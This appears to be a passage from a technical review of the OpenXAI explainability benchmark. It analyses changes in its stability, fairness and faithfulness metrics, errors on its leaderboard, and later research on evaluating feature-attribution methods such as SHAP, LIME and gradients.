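The new formula no longer fails when a single feature's value is zero, but it changes what the score means. When missed payments rise from 0.10 to 0.11 for the loan applicant with values (0.1, 0.9, 0.8), the old formula gives Gradient x Input a ratio of 1. Under the new formula, the input changes by 0.8% and the explanation by 2.0%, so the ratio is 2.4.

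Agarwal and colleagues also changed the rule for choosing a winner. They described scores closer to zero as better in 2022, but lower scores as better in 2024. SmoothGrad's 2022 score of −4.78 on German Credit was the worst of the six under the old rule but would be the best under the new one. In the 2024 results for German Credit, Integrated Gradients wins with −0.78, but Vanilla Gradients would win under the old rule with −0.01.

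Neither change explains most of SmoothGrad's jump. A more important cause is probably the size of the perturbations, whose default standard deviation fell from 0.05 to 0.00001. SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP rely on random samples, so their explanations vary a little even when the input stays the same. The stability metric divides that variation by the change in the input, so a change 5,000 times smaller adds 8.5 to the logarithm of the score for the same variation.

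For a HELOC applicant whose 23 features are all around 0.5, the new perturbations change the input by about 0.002%. If sampling alone changes the explanation by 1%, the ratio of the two changes is 500 and its logarithm is 6.2, far above the 2.75 of Vanilla Gradients, which involves no sampling. Attributions redrawn at random for every input would change by about 140%, which gives a logarithm of about 11.2. The random explanation scored 11.74 on HELOC.

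SmoothGrad's score of 10.00 means it was about 1,400 times less stable than Vanilla Gradients on the same logistic regression. But SmoothGrad averages nearby gradients, which should make an explanation more stable. With unlimited samples, it should be about as stable as the gradient itself, so almost all of the measured instability must come from randomness in the sampling.

The stability ranking has mostly sorted the methods by whether they use random numbers. Averaged over all the datasets, the logarithm of RIS for the logistic regressions is 1.95 for Integrated Gradients, 3.16 for Vanilla Gradients and 3.37 for Gradient x Input, but roughly between 10 and 15 for SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and the random explanation. Between 2022 and 2024, the random explanation's score rose by about 6.5 on HELOC and Adult Income, while that of Vanilla Gradients changed by less than 0.7. SmoothGrad's score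 rose by about 14, which is more than the smaller perturbations alone can explain. The 2022 code may have used the same noise for an input and its neighbours, so that the sampling errors cancelled.

Sampling noise is a problem for users because an applicant could get a different explanation from a second run, but more samples would reduce it. A stability metric is also supposed to measure whether two similar applicants get similar explanations, and this score doesn't.

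On German Credit, SmoothGrad was about 50 times more stable than the random explanation, with a score of 8.87 against 12.84. For the neural network trained on synthetic data, however, SmoothGrad scored 31.27, far worse than the random explanation's 11.58. The standard error of SmoothGrad's score there is 1.00 on the logarithmic scale, as would be expected if a single input out of 1,000 accounted for nearly all of the average. The explanation for that input was probably almost zero, and the formula divides by the explanation's size.

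### Fairness gaps

In 2022, Gradient x Input had the smallest gap in PGI between men and women for the logistic regression on Adult Income and for the neural network on German Credit, at 0.001 in both cases. But it had the largest gap in feature agreement, 0.057, for the logistic regression on German Credit. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues singled out Gradient x Input and SHAP for their gaps in PGU (how much the prediction changes when noise is added to the unimportant features) on Adult Income.

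Those two methods also have a high PGU overall (0.124 and 0.125, against 0.065 for Vanilla Gradients). This alone could produce the wider gaps, so the fairness result may largely repeat the faithfulness result. The model gives fewer women than men a high probability of earning over $50,000, and the same noise changes a probability less when that probability is close to zero. If PGU were half as high for women as for men under every method, the absolute gap for Gradient x Input would be about twice the gap for Vanilla Gradients, and the gap for the random explanation, which has a PGU of 0.130, would be slightly wider than that for Gradient x Input.

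The 2022 gaps for the logistic regression on Adult Income are harder to explain. No method had a PGU gap above 0.006, although men in that dataset are almost three times as likely as women to earn over $50,000.

### Neural networks

For the neural networks, OpenXAI reports only predictive faithfulness. The table shows their 2024 PGI results, including those for Pima, a diabetes dataset.

| Method | Pima | HELOC | Adult Income | German Credit |
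|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | 0.074 | 0.081 | 0.230 | 0.056 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.074 | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.057 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.074 | 0.079 | 0.233 | 0.053 |
| LIME | 0.074 | 0.081 | 0.230 | 0.056 |
| Gradient x Input | 0.070 | 0.046 | 0.071 | 0.065 |
| SHAP | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.063 |
| Random explanation | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.069 | 0.030 |

Methods that measure sensitivity and methods that measure contribution also score differently when the evaluation does not use the model's coefficients. On HELOC and Adult Income, SHAP and Gradient x Input are barely distinguishable from random attributions. PGI also favours methods that report slopes, because a feature can account for most of an applicant's result and still have a gentle slope at the applicant's own value.

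On German Credit the order reverses, and Gradient x Input and SHAP come first. Most columns in this dataset represent single categories. OpenXAI can't change a category slightly, so it flips the column between 0 and 1 with a probability of about 8%. A flip is a large change, and its effect on a neural network may be closer to a contribution than to a slope. But this doesn't explain why both kinds of method tie at 0.026 for the logistic regression, where a flip always shifts the log-odds by the size of the coefficient.

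The German Credit models are also poor, with an accuracy of 64.0% for the logistic regression and 61.5% for the neural network, down from 72% and 75% in 2022. A model that classified every applicant as a good risk would be right about 70% of the time. The drop is probably partly deliberate, since Agarwal and colleagues now give the rarer class more weight in training and limit how often some models may predict the majority class. An explanation can still be faithful to a weak model, so low accuracy doesn't invalidate the scores, but it makes German Credit a poor guide to how the methods would do on a model that a bank might use.

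On the other datasets, the accuracies are close to those of 2022. The neural network beats the logistic regression by 8.4 points on Pima (77.9% against 69.5%) and by 8.6 on the synthetic data. On HELOC, COMPAS, Adult Income, Give Me Some Credit and the Framingham heart data, the two models differ by at most 1.6 points. Most of the benchmark therefore tests explanations on problems where a neural network is little more accurate than a logistic regression, which needs no explanation method.

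The captions also list 1,000 test instances for every dataset, but the test set is a fifth of the data, which is only 200 people for German Credit and 154 for Pima. With so few people, the difference between 0.070 and 0.074 on Pima is too small to be meaningful.

### The leaderboard in January 2026

OpenXAI's public leaderboard still showed the 2022 scores in a copy saved in January 2026, almost two years after the revision. It covered the six original datasets, with separate tables for the two types of model, and listed only the six original methods, although the page invited other researchers to submit theirs. It also left out the random explanation, so visitors could not see which scores were no better than chance.

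Several entries also appear to be in the wrong place:

- For the logistic regression on HELOC, the PGI and PGU columns are the reverse of those in the 2022 paper. SmoothGrad has a PGI of 0.054 and a PGU of 0.177, which makes the best method on both metrics look like the worst.
- The columns for output stability and representation stability are swapped relative to the 2022 paper in the neural-network tables.
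- Gradient x Input has the same eight faithfulness scores for the logistic regressions on German Credit and on the synthetic data. The German Credit row is the wrong one. It shows a rank correlation of 0.890, where the 2022 paper has 0.063.

The fairness table for the neural network on Adult Income had "TBD" in place of every score for output stability.

Agarwal and colleagues listed the leaderboards among their main contributions in 2022 but not in the 2024 abstract, where they still say that users can add their own methods to the leaderboards. Anyone who did so with the current code would get misleading comparisons. For example, a researcher who reran SmoothGrad on German Credit and got the 2024 score of 8.87 would see it on the leaderboard beside a score of −4.78 for the same method.

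## What studies from 2023 to 2026 say about such tests

Correcting the leaderboard would not show whether its metrics measure faithfulness. Most early work on that question used image classifiers.

### Metrics that disagree

In *M4* (2023), Li, Du and colleagues, including Himabindu Lakkaraju of the OpenXAI team, extended faithfulness tests to images and text. They ran one set of metrics on ResNets, MobileNets and Transformers, and sorted the metrics into three groups by the kind of ground truth each needs. This covers a much wider range of data and networks than OpenXAI, which uses tabular data and small networks, but running the same metrics in more settings does not show that they measure the same thing.

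In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) compared 14 metrics for explanation methods on eight image datasets. The metrics did not rank the methods in roughly the same order, and Gevaert and colleagues concluded that they measure different properties. A method's scores on one dataset also did not reliably predict its scores on another. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did not always beat DeepLIFT, which needs less computation but has less theory behind it.

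They advise running the metrics again for every new dataset and model. A bank that followed this advice could use OpenXAI's code on its own model, but could not use OpenXAI's published scores to choose an explanation method.

### Replacement values

One source of disagreement is the value used to replace a removed feature. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with more than 15 explanation methods and over 2,000 images. They replaced the deleted pixels with noise, with a single value such as zero or the mean, with local averages, and in several other ways. The methods ranked differently depending on the replacement.

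They also proved that the problem exists for linear models. Gradient x Input and Integrated Gradients get the best possible deletion score when the tester replaces features with zeros, while Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad get it when the tester adds uniform noise.

Setting a feature to zero removes its contribution, so for the loan applicant, income has the largest effect (0.9) and missed payments the smallest (0.2). Adding noise, as PGI does, instead measures sensitivity, which depends on the coefficients, so missed payments rank first.

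The insertion test gave much steadier rankings across 11 replacements, but probably for a bad reason. It starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, unlike anything the network saw in training. About 80% of the insertion score came from such abnormal images, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. A method can therefore do well on insertion by quickly restoring a normal-looking picture. Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate replacement image for each network, designed to activate none of the features in the network's second-to-last layer. This image removes information with less distortion than the usual replacements.

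### What an attribution can reveal

Suppose the tests were sound. An attribution might still lack the information a user wants from it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this is so for a large class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The methods in this class have two properties:

- They are complete, so the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference inputs: $\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$, where $\mu$ is the distribution of reference inputs.
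- They are linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

The user in the theorem wants to know how the model responds when one feature changes by up to some amount $\delta$. For example, would fewer missed payments lower this applicant's estimated risk? The user sees only the attributions and must decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

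$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves equality, so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The proof assumes that the feature is continuous around the applicant's value and that some reference inputs lie outside the range being studied. It also assumes that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

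For example, suppose a model has one feature, with a value of 0 in the reference input and 0.5 for the applicant. Model A is $f(z)=2z$, which gives 1 at the applicant's value. Model B rises with slope 6 until it reaches 1.5 at $z=0.25$, then falls with slope −2, so it also gives 1 at the applicant's value. Completeness requires the feature's attribution to be 1 in both models. But a small increase from the applicant's value raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B, and the gradients, 2 and −2, show this difference.

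This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. For the simple models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that for certain reference distributions the attribution at $x=1$ has the opposite sign to the slope 25% to 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, some tabular and some image. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance at identifying which way to move a feature and whether the model responded to it at all. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but all five methods were close to chance on images.

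OpenXAI's version of Integrated Gradients is not complete, because it omits the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$. The theorem still applies whenever that factor is nonzero, since the user knows the factor and can multiply it back in. So the method's high PGI on OpenXAI's neural networks reflects those particular networks, which are probably close to linear on most of the datasets. The same method could mislead a user about a more sharply curved model.

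Attributions still identify the behaviour of a linear model, and a gradient reliably describes the effect of a very small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model many times. A loan officer who wants to know whether fewer missed payments would help an applicant can enter a lower number and look at the output.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the theorem too broadly, as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, but it fails when someone uses a contribution to predict what would happen if the feature changed. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

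### Testing without a reference explanation

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) made the most direct criticism of OpenXAI's metrics in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. They object that a logistic regression's coefficients are the same for everyone, so a test based on them rewards giving every applicant the same explanation. This objection is fair if an explanation is meant to show how much each feature contributed to a prediction, but ranking the features by how sensitive the prediction is to them does give the same order for every applicant.

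They also point out that the six agreement metrics use only ranks and signs. An explanation that ranks the first of two features higher and gives both a positive sign gets a perfect score whether the model's coefficients are (0.99, 0.01) or (0.99, 0.98). Yet the second feature hardly matters in the first model, while in the other it matters almost as much as the first feature.

One objection to PGI and PGU is that they work in much the same way as the methods they are supposed to judge. LIME also perturbs the input, and its coefficients approach the gradient as the perturbations shrink, so these metrics will tend to give good scores to both LIME and gradient explanations. In one example, a model outputs 1 whenever the first of two features is above zero. At the point (2, 2), small noise never changes the output, so PGI is zero whichever feature the explanation ranks first. OpenXAI is less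 exposed to this failure because it measures changes in the predicted probability, which usually shifts a little even when the predicted class stays the same.

As an alternative, Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, which tests whether the top features can predict the model's output:

1. Take the explanation's top $n$ features by absolute value.
2. Find the $k$ people in the dataset who are most similar to the applicant on those features alone.
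3. Use the model's predictions for those people to guess its prediction for the applicant.
4. Repeat for everyone, and report how often the guess is right.

AXE uses only real data points, so it needs neither a reference explanation nor artificial inputs.

They tested AXE on an attack that Lakkaraju and others published in 2019. The attacker builds a model that discriminates by sex or race on real people but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations then attribute the model's predictions to a harmless "foil" feature. A good metric should score explanations that name the protected feature higher. Across ten versions of the attack on three datasets, PGI failed three times, PGU seven times and AXE never. In one attack on German Credit, PGI gave the correct explanation 0.032 and the false one 0.148, while AXE gave them 1.000 and 0.680.

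This is good evidence against relying on PGI and PGU when someone may have designed the model to deceive, but weaker evidence for AXE. The foils predicted the model's output in only 68% to 77% of cases, so they were easy to reject. A feature that the model doesn't use, but that closely tracks one it does, would score almost as well. AXE also doesn't take signs into account, so reversing every sign in an explanation would not change its score.

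Rawal and colleagues also reran part of OpenXAI and found that the random explanation ranked particularly well on PGI and PGU. This fits poorly with OpenXAI's own 2024 scores, in which the random explanation usually has the lowest PGI, although SHAP's PGI is only slightly higher on some datasets.

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), Rawal, Delaney and colleagues extend this argument to groups of models that make the same predictions in different ways. They argue that comparison with a reference explanation hides these differences, and that AXE can detect when a model uses a protected attribute. The 2025 AXE algorithm can't always do this, because it uses only the model's predictions on the dataset. If two models agree on every row, any given explanation gets the same AXE score for both, even if only one of them uses the protected attribute.

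### Tabular data in 2026

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted the metrics into 41 groups and found no agreement on which to use. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) then ran five metrics on 32 tabular datasets, many more than OpenXAI has. It used LIME, Kernel SHAP (the sampled version of SHAP) and Feature Ablation to explain logistic regressions and two kinds of decision-tree model. Feature Ablation replaces each feature with its average and records how far the output moves.

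The table shows mean scores for the largest group in the study, models with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) between 70% and 75%. The scores are for cases that all three models classified correctly.

| Method | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Max Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.196 | 0.495 | 0.375 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.450 | 0.500 | 1.765 |
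| Feature Ablation | 0.905 | 0.488 | 0.837 |

The first two columns are both meant to measure faithfulness, but Faithfulness Estimate separates the methods widely, while Selectivity, which removes features in order of importance, hardly separates them. According to Pereira and colleagues, Feature Ablation scores high on Faithfulness Estimate because both perturb features in much the same way. OpenXAI's perfect scores for gradients on logistic regressions have a similar cause.

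LIME was the least faithful method by the first metric and the most stable by the third, so stability is a poor proxy for faithfulness. Kernel SHAP's instability may be partly sampling noise, since it used 200 samples per explanation on datasets that averaged 93 features. The study did not include random explanations, so it can't show whether a Selectivity of about 0.5 is better than chance.

Some researchers have gone back to synthetic data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the labels from those that influence the model, and uses controlled data to find the features that influence the model. This distinction takes into account Faber and colleagues' objection to earlier synthetic tests.

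### Choosing a test by its use

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that no single metric could settle these disputes, because an explanation can be read as different claims about the model. For example, "these two features matter most" could mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it.

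They constructed a model with four on-off features and an output of 20 when all four are on. Three explanations each pick a different top two:

| Top two features | Output with only these two on | Output with these two off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 |

Sufficiency measures how much of the output the chosen features preserve by themselves, so features 2 and 3 score best. Comprehensiveness measures how much of the output is lost without them, so features 3 and 4 score best. The explanation that picks features 1 and 2 ranks last of the three on both metrics, even though it correctly reports that switching off each feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, which makes it perfect by a third metric, infidelity. Shanklin and colleagues class PGI with comprehensiveness and PGU with sufficiency.

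Shanklin and colleagues advise deciding what the explanation is for and then justifying the test by that use. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The notice has to give the principal reasons, and the official guidance says these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by a form of Shapley value, measured against an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues recommend a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the application fell short.

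It is less clear that Shapley values pick the right reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice listing the two largest reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would remove the full 4. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

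Testing one feature at a time does not work in every case. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the test attributes the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer a way to argue about the choice but no formula for making it.

### Language models

A large language model has no short list of coefficients to use as a reference explanation, and deleting words from a sentence creates unnatural inputs, much as deleting pixels does. But researchers can change a model's internal activity and see how its output changes. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method for SAE Features* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) used this approach to test SHAP on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and is tiny by 2026 standards.

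One study used a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split GPT-2's internal activity into 32,768 features, few of which are active at once. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative film reviews using those features, and used SHAP to explain the probe. They then increased features inside GPT-2 one at a time and measured how much its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

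For a linear probe, SHAP's importance ranking of 116 features had a correlation of 0.256 with the measured effects. Its correlation with the direction of the effects was −0.054, indistinguishable from zero. The probe's own coefficients correlated better with direction (0.410) than with importance (0.096). With a small neural network as the probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of Gradient x Input agreed with each other fairly well (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), but their correlations with the measured importance were only 0.20 to 0.28. Agreement between explanation methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

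The direction result is weaker evidence about SHAP than it seems. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value in the sentence and its average in a background sample. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these values over 2,000 sentences drawn from the same collection as the background sample, so the differences should nearly cancel, leaving the sign of the average largely to chance. When they used SHAP values for individual sentences, the correlation with direction was 0.144 among active features, which is better but still low.

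SHAP explained the probe, but the interventions changed GPT-2, so SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still fail this test if GPT-2 uses the features differently. That failure matters to anyone who wants to understand the language model, but it does not necessarily mean that SHAP explained the probe badly.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed, then measured how well SHAP found the affected features. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 when they added a phrase with clear sentiment, but only 0.520 when they deleted a sentiment word. They used one model, one layer and one task, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

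OpenXAI never tested explanations of a language model's internal features.
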